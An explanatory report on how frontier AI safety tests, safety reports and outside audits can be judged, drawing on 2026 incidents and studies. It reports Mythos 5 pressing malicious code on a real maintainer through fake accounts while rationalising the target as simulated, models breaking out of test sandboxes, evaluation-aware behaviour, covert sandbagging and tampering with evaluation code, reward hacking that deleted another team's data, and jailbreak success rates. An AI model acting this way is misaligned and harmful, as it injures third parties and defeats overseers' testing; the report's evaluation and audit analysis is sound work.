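The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an unplanned chance to compare a test with reality. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a series of hacking challenges on a simulated network, with real internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case. The model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it, but the attempt failed. Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", but the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

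Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation to see whether better information would have stopped the model. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited that summary just before the attack, adding facts showing that the maintainer was a real outsider, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run they observed. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. But when they simply asked the model about the same situation, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person.

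These replays are a good reason not to excuse bad behaviour when the model has written that nothing is real. Mythos 5 often reached that conclusion on bad grounds, for instance by taking a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. Every clearly invalid argument that the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, which let the model continue. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

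Good behaviour is harder to interpret. In a second experiment, the researchers put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. Among Anthropic's later models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in none.

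The later models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their conduct was being tested, both during the runs and when researchers asked them afterwards. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs, and identified the purpose in 45 percent when asked. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed to the improvement, while UK AISI cannot rule out that the models were careful because they recognised the test.

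Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 percent of the time and three other models between 0 and 13 percent. The replays confirm the difference between the models but don't explain it, and the models' stated reasons don't settle the cause. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. Its successors mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Both a better-trained model and a model that expected someone to grade its reasoning would write this.

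Recognising the test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It might not have carried out some of its attacks on a real network, so UK AISI left the model out of its replays of the incident.

### When AI does the testing

Models other than the one under test could also spoil the result, because developers and evaluators now use AI for much of the testing. In UK AISI's hacking challenges, Claude Opus 5 ran the simulations. OpenAI used one of its models to produce the results of simulated actions and another to search GPT-6 Astra's reasoning for signs that it was tailoring its behaviour to its graders. Developers and evaluators have little choice, since no team of people could read tens of thousands of long transcripts before a release.

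A test can also go wrong because the AI running it did poor work. Suppose Corvid 4 writes the virology test for Corvid 5 and makes the questions easier than it could have. Corvid 5 may not detect the problem, and an auditor would find the test on file, properly dated and signed. OpenAI lists this danger in the GPT-6.2 card, saying that a model could alter evaluation code or results, or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments, in contributions that "may look like ordinary work".

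A model could also spoil the work just by doing less than its best. Suppose Corvid 4 completes 50 percent of a set of coding tasks when told they are for a new product, but only 40 percent when told the same tasks are for safety research. If the model doesn't mention that it held back, Corvid will mistake the weaker work for the model's best.

An open refusal would do much less damage to Corvid's testing programme than covert underperformance, because the company would know that the work was missing. Covert underperformance is harder to establish. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-6 Astra card that it would be difficult to tell from a model's actions alone whether poor work on safety research was deliberate or due to a lack of ability.

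Corvid would lose a fifth of the model's output to the gap in this example, but someone glancing over a week's work would not notice it. A tester would need nearly 400 independent graded items under each description to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of that size at the usual 5 percent significance level.

The same card reports that UK AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would sabotage safety research and found no sabotage and very few refusals. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, an earlier study of four other models by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, also found no confirmed sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to help. UK AISI warned at the time that its method could miss sabotage by a sophisticated model that acted only when confident of success. A finding of "no sabotage" therefore covers only the forms of sabotage that the tester thought to look for.

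Corvid can reduce the risk by having people, or another company's model, redo a random sample of its AI's testing work. It can also give its AI some of the same work under a neutral description, though this helps only if the AI can't guess what the work is for. Both measures take time.

### What developers can disclose, and how far it helps

A safety report should give the rate of recognition for each test, because the rate can vary widely between tests. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks but in about half of Apollo's samples at maximum effort. The rate also depends on how recognition is measured. Mythos 5's rate was 2 percent unprompted and 45 percent when it was asked directly. A direct question can lead the model to say it recognised the test, while a count of written remarks misses any recognition the model doesn't write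 down. Transformer notes that GPT-6 Astra writes out less of its reasoning than its predecessor, so its true rate may be higher than the recorded one. A low recorded rate is therefore only a weak reason to trust a reassuring result, though a high one is a good reason to doubt it. An auditor can at least ask what counted as a remark and read a sample of the transcripts.

Developers can also report results with and without the runs in which the model mentioned a test. OpenAI did this for its simulated coding tasks. Across 54,218 tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, a fall of 53 percent. Among tasks where neither model showed awareness, the fall was about 57 percent, so written awareness does not explain the improvement. This check is easy for anyone who has kept the transcripts, but it still counts a model as unaware if it recognises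 a test without mentioning it. If models recognise extreme scenarios more easily, the remaining tests may also be milder. Suppressing recognition inside the model, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, comes closer to isolating the effect of recognition, but it requires access to the model's internals and may affect more than recognition.

More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise. OpenAI built its coding simulation from real tasks that its own staff had set. When a judge model compared the original record of a task with GPT-6 Astra's simulated one, it mistook the simulation for the original 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it could not tell them apart. That is impressive, although GPT-6 Astra may be better at telling them apart than the older model that did the judging. The method can only replay the kinds of task that people have already set, and OpenAI's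 staff do not ask Codex, its coding agent, to help them build weapons. Realism can also create risks. UK AISI's July test was realistic because the model had access to the real internet and the person on the other end was real. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests, which is safer but probably makes the tests easier to recognise.

The most direct check is to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release, which the tests are supposed to predict. If Corvid's simulations produced 6 serious flags per 10,000 tasks and its customers' use produces 30, either the model behaved better under test or the customers set it different work, and an auditor can ask Corvid to find out which. The answer comes too late for the release decision, though it can still inform the next one. The comparison also depends on the monitor, which may miss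 the same things before and after release. For the rarest and worst harms, a few months of use may contain no cases. Sandbagging might still be detectable. If biologists get noticeably better help from Corvid 4 in their ordinary work than its test scores suggest, Corvid has a reason to run the virology test again.

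## How can a reader judge a published safety report?

An auditor may get to read Corvid's transcripts, but most people who want to know whether Corvid 4 is dangerous have only the safety report. They can't rerun the virology test, because Corvid keeps the questions private, and they can't see any tests that Corvid left out. They can still check whether the report gives enough detail to judge each test, and whether the results support Corvid's conclusions. Researchers and campaigners have written several sets of criteria for reading such documents, and use some of them to publicly grade developers.

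### Reading one test closely

Suppose this is the whole biology section of Corvid's report: "Corvid 4 answered 41 percent of our virology questions correctly, which is below expert level. We conclude that it would not meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon."

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. They revised the criteria after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and none for the rest. Some criteria apply only to tests graded by people and others only to tests graded by an AI model, so only 20 of the 28 apply to a multiple-choice test with a human comparison group. The details must appear in the report itself, so a developer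 gets no credit for a method it describes only in a separate paper.

Corvid's two sentences would score close to zero. They don't give a *threat model*, an account of who might misuse the model and how. STREAM's sample answer describes a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make a dangerous agent. A score of 41 percent could matter a great deal to such a group but not to a government laboratory with its own virologists.

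The passage also omits the sample size. The 95 percent margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way if Corvid asked 300 questions, and about 18 if it asked 30. STREAM calls for a measure of this uncertainty and the number of times the developer ran the test.

Nor can a reader tell how hard Corvid tried to get good answers. On *elicitation*, STREAM asks which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were active and what techniques the testers used. A low score may mean only that filters blocked the questions. (Safeguards don't always lower scores. McCaslin and colleagues note that models with them sometimes do better, perhaps because the training that removes refusals also damages the model's abilities.)

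"Below expert level" implies a *human baseline*, so a reader needs to know who the experts were and how they were tested. If 12 virologists averaged 45 percent, the test wouldn't show that Corvid 4 was worse than they were, because the model's plausible range runs from about 35 to 47 percent. The virologists might also have had only ten minutes and no reference books, which could have lowered their scores.

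A reader should then check whether the developer *stated in advance what result would have changed the decision*. Corvid's framework does this in its promise about models that match virologists. To earn full credit under STREAM, a developer must state which scores would count for or against a dangerous ability, and whether it chose them before running the test. In STREAM's sample answer, the developer registers beforehand that a score below 60 percent, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence against expert-level skill, and that a higher score would call for more testing.

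The last check is the *link from result to conclusion*, where Corvid made a plain mistake. It compared the model with experts but drew a conclusion about everyone. Even if Corvid 4 performs worse than a virologist, it may perform far better than the undergraduate who wants its help.

Corvid could fix the passage without changing the test. It could add that the model answered 300 questions with its filters off, with one attempt at each and no search tool. It could also report that 12 virologists averaged 45 percent and 20 biology undergraduates averaged 30 percent. These details would make Corvid look worse, but they would show readers that the model beat the undergraduates and might already match the virologists, in which case the framework calls for filters.

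The same checks work, with some changes, on a real result from 2026. In Apollo Research's test for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. The threat is an AI that quietly sabotages research, so the test measures a tendency rather than an ability. A human baseline would be of little use to a reader here, and the older model is a sensible substitute.

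Because Apollo's figures include sample sizes, a reader can work out the uncertainty. The 95 percent intervals are about 0.10 to 0.27 percent for the newer model and 27 to 46 percent for the older one, so chance doesn't explain the difference. But all 10,000 runs used one simulated task, and the interval doesn't cover other tasks. Two elicitation problems, the short testing time and the model's awareness of being tested, also weaken the result. Apollo acknowledged this and drew no firm conclusion from the low rates, so its conclusion fits its result better than Corvid's did. A reader also needs to know what rate would have led OpenAI to delay the release, because whether 0.17 percent is low enough depends on a limit that someone has to set beforehand.

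McCaslin and colleagues found that developers' reports often omit basic details of method. Some change a public benchmark without clearly explaining how. For example, OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a laboratory-protocol benchmark that the company had converted from multiple choice to open-ended questions. This probably made the test more realistic, but scores on the new version aren't comparable with published scores on the old one. A follow-up paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard to find where a few more details would help readers. All three reports came out before the standard did, so the comparison provides a baseline for later reports but doesn't test whether developers follow the standard.

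### What the published grades measure

STREAM grades one test at a time, while the better-known rankings grade a company's disclosures or policies as a whole. A high rank is therefore only indirect evidence about any particular test.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators, covering what goes into a model, the model itself and what happens to it after release. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that 14 of the 19 developers asked for information supplied it, and that the average rose to 58. The average fell to 40 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). That edition added indicators and companies, which may explain part of the fall, so the drop is not a reliable measure of how much less a typical developer disclosed.

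The index's findings about testing are more useful to a reader of safety reports than its averages. Developers usually disclose that they have tested for risks, but they say much less about their methods, the role of outsiders, and whether test questions had leaked into the training data. The five developers in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranked in the middle. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little to gain from a very high one.

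The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. For the July edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents and a 35-question survey that five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' letter grades within each domain, then averaged the domains. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

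Risk assessment is the domain most closely related to the quality of testing. Its six indicators cover tests of dangerous capabilities, disclosure of elicitation methods, human uplift trials, independent review of the tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, the highest grade in this domain. But risk assessment makes up only a sixth of the overall grade. Going from an F to an A in it would raise a company's overall score by 0.67 points on a scale where an A is worth 4, slightly less than the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta.

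Some of the other indicators have little to do with testing. Under information sharing, a company gets credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Neither indicator helps a reader decide whether to believe a test result, such as a virology score, though readers who share the institute's views may want to know about both.

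The nonprofit SaferAI grades safety frameworks instead. These matter to readers of safety reports because a framework should state which results would change what the company does. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 weighted criteria, drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave less credit for phrases such as "may consider" than for firm commitments.

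Overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, so the low scores don't mean that these companies are negligent by the industry's own standards. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have reached 54 percent, three times the median. No company reached 25 percent on defining how much risk it was willing to accept. Without that definition, a reader of the safety report can't tell whether a result shows more risk than the company would accept.

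Readers should treat these scores with some care because SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent. The paper discloses this and publishes the reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them. Scores also go out of date. SaferAI graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

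The rankings can also disagree. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring after release. The Future of Life Institute, which looked at a wider range of conduct, ranked Google DeepMind well above Meta. Both results can be right, because a framework contains only what a company has promised. xAI's framework scored 16 percent, close to the median, but xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card despite committing in that framework to share test results.

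| Instrument | What it grades | Criteria | Scoring | Latest results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | One chemical or biological test in a safety report | 28, not all applicable to every test | 0, 0.5 or 1 for each | Compared with three reports from spring 2025 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | A developer's disclosures | 100 | Total out of 100 | Average of 40 (2025) |
| AI Safety Index | A company's safety practices | 37 in six domains | Experts' letter grades | C+ to F (July 2026) |
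| SaferAI's framework grading | A developer's safety framework | 65, weighted | 0 to 100 percent | 8 to 34 percent, median 18 (2025) |

### A complete account of a weak test

All four instruments depend heavily on what companies disclose. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can satisfy STREAM even if its tests are "highly flawed", as long as it gives readers what they need to find the flaws. Stelling and colleagues give credit for setting a capability threshold, but acknowledge that their method can't detect one set too high to catch a dangerous model. The Future of Life Institute's experts judge quality, but mostly from what the companies chose to publish. The institute can't verify the companies' claims and assumes that official reports are truthful. It also can't always distinguish a company that tests badly from one that tests well but doesn't disclose it.

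In its fuller passage about the virology test, Corvid could earn full marks for describing its elicitation by stating clearly that the model had one attempt at each question and no search tool. A rival that gave its model 50 attempts and a search tool, but described this in a vague sentence, would score lower, even though its test would be much better evidence.

A report's length is an even poorer guide. Corvid could fill 200 pages with scores from public benchmarks, most of which have little to do with catastrophic risk. A useful account of a test can be short. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

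Publishing these details is still useful, because outsiders can't criticise a test they know nothing about. Once Corvid has admitted in print that the model had no search tool, a virologist or a regulator can object, and Corvid has to improve the test or defend it. A developer that expects such objections may run a better test in the first place. McCaslin and colleagues point to clinical medicine, the social sciences and machine learning, where reporting standards have helped with similar problems. They also tried to make STREAM hard to satisfy with empty text. They ask about such things as the question-writers' experience and whether anyone independently checked the answers, rather than asking how the developer created the test.

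The reply is right but incomplete. A developer that publishes the details of a weak test deserves more trust than one that hides them, but disclosure only leads to better tests if a competent person reads the report in time to act on it. Developers usually publish safety reports when they release the model, so the first outside criticism comes when customers are already using it. Others may be unable to repeat a test that used private questions or an unreleased version of the model, even if the report is very detailed. STREAM covers only the tests in a report, so it can't reveal that Corvid ran two virology tests and published the more reassuring one.

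Some details are also too dangerous to publish. STREAM lets a developer withhold them without penalty if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report. This is a sensible compromise, but the reader must then trust that body's judgement on the questions where an error could do the most harm.

### Testing the model after release

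Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test some of the developer's claims. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker has results for 78 model releases and 17 benchmarks, though not every model has been tested on every benchmark. Gray Swan developed 12 of the benchmarks with the chipmaker NVIDIA (Gray Swan, 2026).

Two of the benchmarks test safeguards against helping with chemical and biological weapons. Gray Swan tries to get past these safeguards with jailbreaks, in single messages and in longer conversations, and publishes the chance that one attempt succeeds. For biological weapons, that chance was 2.9 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

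If Corvid reported that its filters blocked all 1,000 dangerous requests in a test, a reader could infer a failure rate below about 0.3 percent. If the tracker showed 3 percent, ten times as high, the two figures could both be accurate. For instance, Corvid might have used plain requests while Gray Swan used jailbreaks that had worked in its public hacking competitions. In that case, the reader would learn that Corvid's figure doesn't apply to determined attackers, and could ask why the report didn't mention this.

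A tracker of this kind can't check every claim. Outsiders normally test the product as sold, with its safeguards on, so they learn little about what the model could do without them. They can't test a model that Corvid uses only internally. Testing after release also doesn't solve the problem of models that recognise tests.

Gray Swan also measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent passes the check on a task without properly doing the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one case, an agent was asked to free up space in shared file storage and deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, an older Google model, in 62.8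 percent.

Each score is an average across the 25 scenarios, so it can hide large differences between them. A score of 0.8 percent could mean that the agent cheated a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the others, and a score of 8.0 percent could mean that it cheated every time in two scenarios and never in the rest. A company choosing an agent for a particular job would want to see the result for each scenario, especially since agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day, as Gray Swan points out in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

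Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the results. It sells software that protects AI systems from attack, so alarming scores could increase its sales. It also works for the companies it ranks. In a funding announcement in May, Gray Swan (2026) named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its users and counted 11 recent system cards that cite its work. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, and OpenAI's models took the first four places in the reward-hacking test.

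None of this shows that the scores are wrong. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, keeps editorial control, has a published policy on conflicts of interest and lets anyone reuse the data. NVIDIA doesn't seem to have received favourable treatment for its partnership with Gray Swan, since one of its models was the easiest to break in Gray Swan's November hacking competition. But Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions happen to suit some models better than others.

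Results from a second tester can help a reader judge a safety report. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs its own test of cheating, called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives a cheating rate of 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the best performer, and 39 percent for the runner-up, Muse Spark 1.3. Opus 5.5 also did well on Gray Swan's test, scoring 4.1 percent, and the two results together are better evidence than either alone. OpenAI led on Gray Swan's test, but none of its models came in the top two on CheatBench, though the two groups may have tested different versions. The absolute rates depend on the scenarios each group wrote, so if Corvid's report claimed that Corvid 4 "cheats in only 4 percent of tasks", a reader would need to know which tasks.

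## How much must an outside auditor see?

A reader of Corvid's safety report can't know about a virology test that Corvid ran and left out. An auditor could find it, but only with access to the test logs. What an auditor can catch depends on access to the model, access to the company's records and staff, time, and scope, which means how much of the company the auditor may examine besides one model. Each helps expose different false claims, and plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of another.

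### What each kind of access can expose

To let an auditor properly test the claim that Corvid 4 can't help a novice grow a virus, Corvid can switch off its filters and supply a version of the model that was never trained to refuse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call this *black-box* access, because the auditor still only sends questions and reads the answers, sometimes with the model's chain of thought. *Grey-box* access also gives the auditor a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and the ability to train it further. *White-box* access covers all of the model's internals, which may reveal sandbagging that doesn't show in its answers.

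Deeper access also saves work. An auditor who can only collect answers needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an answer that the model gives once in 1,000 times. With grey-box access, the auditor can calculate that answer's probability directly if it is short and the auditor can specify it in advance.

To check whether Corvid ran its tests before releasing Corvid 4, published all the results and followed its framework, an auditor needs logs, records of decisions and conversations with staff. Questioning the model cannot show any of this. An engineer might mention something nobody wrote down, such as that the head of safety objected to the release and was overruled.

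The time given to outside experts matters most when a company says they looked for a danger and found none. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with three weeks or less find the obvious problems but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed.

A narrow scope can create a false overall impression even when every statement is true. Corvid 4 may be as safe as Corvid says, while staff use a much more capable Corvid 5 internally with few safeguards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call it an *abstraction error* when someone examines a part and draws a conclusion about the whole.

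### What 141,000 test records contained

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of its own hacking tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into the systems of a real organisation, as it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

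Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 test runs involved a break-in. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the test machines had a live connection because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that ran the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a production database. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 systems ran it before it was removed about an hour later. A third model scanned around 9,000 online targets and broke into one organisation, then stopped when it identified the system as real.

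Anthropic had believed the tests were sealed off, so a summary written in good faith would have repeated the mistake. The evidence against this belief was in the transcripts, some of which were months old.

Reading a sample of the transcripts would probably not have helped. With six bad runs among 141,006, an auditor who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing one. An even chance would have required reading about 15,400, which would take more than 2,500 hours at ten minutes each.

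Anthropic used an AI agent to search, and the agent missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff discovered the gap in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The missing transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. So an auditor needs permission to read the records and some assurance that they are complete. The episode also slightly supports outside review, because preparing for it led Anthropic to find the gap before METR had read the transcripts.

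Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those, and Anthropic found no other case as serious. That is reassuring, but one Claude model was reviewing the conduct of other Claude models, so an auditor would want people to recheck a sample.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence, so readers need to know what evidence each one used. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, with auditors relying less on the company's own claims at each higher level.

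| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the audit can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some documents; interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
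| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key models; samples of logs; computing and decision records; past incidents; staff from several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked results; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Continuous, over several years | White-box access to all models; any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
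| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised hardware suppliers |

At AAL-1, Corvid might state in writing that it ran the virology test in March, and the auditor would accept this unless something looked badly wrong. At AAL-2, the auditor would open the logs, rerun some of Corvid's tests and check that the model Corvid tested is the one it sells. At AAL-3, the auditor would already have been at Corvid when it ran the test. At AAL-4, the auditor would assume that Corvid is trying to deceive them and has plenty of money to do so. Brundage and colleagues borrowed that standard from arms control, and think it may one day be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

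"Frontier AI Auditing" put the best existing reviews at AAL-1 in January 2026. It expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and possibly AAL-3 in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the levels above that. Even $5 million a year would be less than 1 percent of revenue for any developer large enough to need the Illinois audit, so cost is not a strong argument against the higher levels.

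The scale rests on reasoning and on precedents from other industries, not on trials in which auditors looked for planted faults, so nobody knows how often an AAL-2 audit would catch a cherry-picked result. Several of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such reviews and would gain from a demand for deeper ones. But the scale requires auditors to state what their audit could not have found, which is useful even if the boundaries between levels turn out to be wrong.

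### "Appropriate" access in the EU

The EU's Code of Practice requires providers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. It gives 20 business days as an example of appropriate time but otherwise leaves the amounts open. Under the Code, an appropriate measure may follow best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match an access level to each of the three.

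| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including earlier versions, a version without refusals, chains of thought, and filters on or off | Standing instructions to the model; hazardous topics in the training data; the design and performance of safeguards; statements about the company's own results | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
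| AL2 | Adds grey-box access, including further training | Adds detailed test methods and the model's tool settings | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | Adds white-box access | Adds the contents of training data, and full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

They suggest AL1 for a minor update or a low-risk model, AL2 for a large jump in ability, and AL3 where the release decision depends on the evaluation. This is their reading of the Code, not the AI Office's, and they acknowledge that it leaves room for disagreement. They used only public information about what companies had provided.

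The two scales have similar names but measure different things. AL1 to AL3 describe the access an evaluator needs to test one model, while AAL-1 to AAL-4 describe how far to trust an audit, which may cover a whole company. An evaluator with five weeks of AL3 access to Corvid 4 could learn a great deal about that model but nothing about Corvid 5. On the AAL scale, that work would have the depth of AAL-3 but the length and scope of AAL-1.

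### What the Illinois auditor may see

Illinois's rules don't fit neatly on either scale. The Illinois General Assembly's Act gives the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act. The audit is as wide in scope as at AAL-2, since it covers the developer's internal controls and its reports on models it uses internally. But the Act sets no minimum time and doesn't mention access to the model or interviews with staff. An auditor can argue that both are necessary, particularly since documents alone make it hard to judge whether senior safety staff have any real power.

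What counts as "reasonably necessary" also depends on what the developer has promised. If Corvid promises in its framework to have two outside laboratories run tests, the auditor needs the contracts, the dates and the laboratories' findings. If Corvid promises only "suitable benchmarks", a sheet of scores might be enough. A vague framework therefore also weakens the auditor's claim to access.

The Act lets the developer impose security rules on the auditor to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The developer can require the auditor to read materials on its premises, and can restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. Reading on site causes the auditor some inconvenience. A ban on notes could do much more damage, because nobody can compare thousands of log entries from memory, and a second auditor would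 have no working papers to check. The Act doesn't specify who decides whether a restriction goes too far.

State officials have no right under the audit provisions to see the unredacted report. The developer sends a redacted version to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If they ask for access to the report, the Act grants it "with redactions". The developer makes these redactions on the same grounds as in its transparency reports. It must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

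Another section exempts from public-records requests any unredacted audit reports and auditor's notes that officials hold. Lawmakers evidently expected officials might sometimes obtain these documents, perhaps because a developer hands them over or the attorney general sues. But under these provisions, an official who suspects that Corvid has blacked out the worst finding can't simply demand to read it.

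The Act leaves a similar gap for employees who want to help the auditor. It protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the agency, the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, but it does not list the auditor. Illinois's general whistleblower law still applies.

### What outside evaluators have received

In 2025, companies mostly gave evaluators a model and a few days to test it. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it gave early versions and final release candidates of its o3 model to METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the British and American government institutes. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found no company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, and no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods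 on a closed model. By their reading of the Code, some of the best-known reviews of 2025 were too short to meet even the lowest level.

Government institutes sometimes had more access to safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safety filters and details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. The institutes could then look for weaknesses directly instead of inferring them from which questions were blocked.

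That autumn, METR began a different sort of review, based mainly on records. Anthropic had written a report arguing that its Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, and asked METR to check it. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a critical review by one of its own teams, sample data from its tests, written answers and interviews with key staff. METR also had Anthropic complete a checklist of the assumptions the argument depended on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

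METR agreed that the risk was low but thought some of the reasoning was overconfident. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might do simple misaligned reasoning without writing it down. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response. METR could also tell readers that Anthropic's redactions were small and, on balance, justified, which they couldn't have worked out for themselves. Readers still had to trust METR on the checklist, because it could not publish Anthropic's answers.

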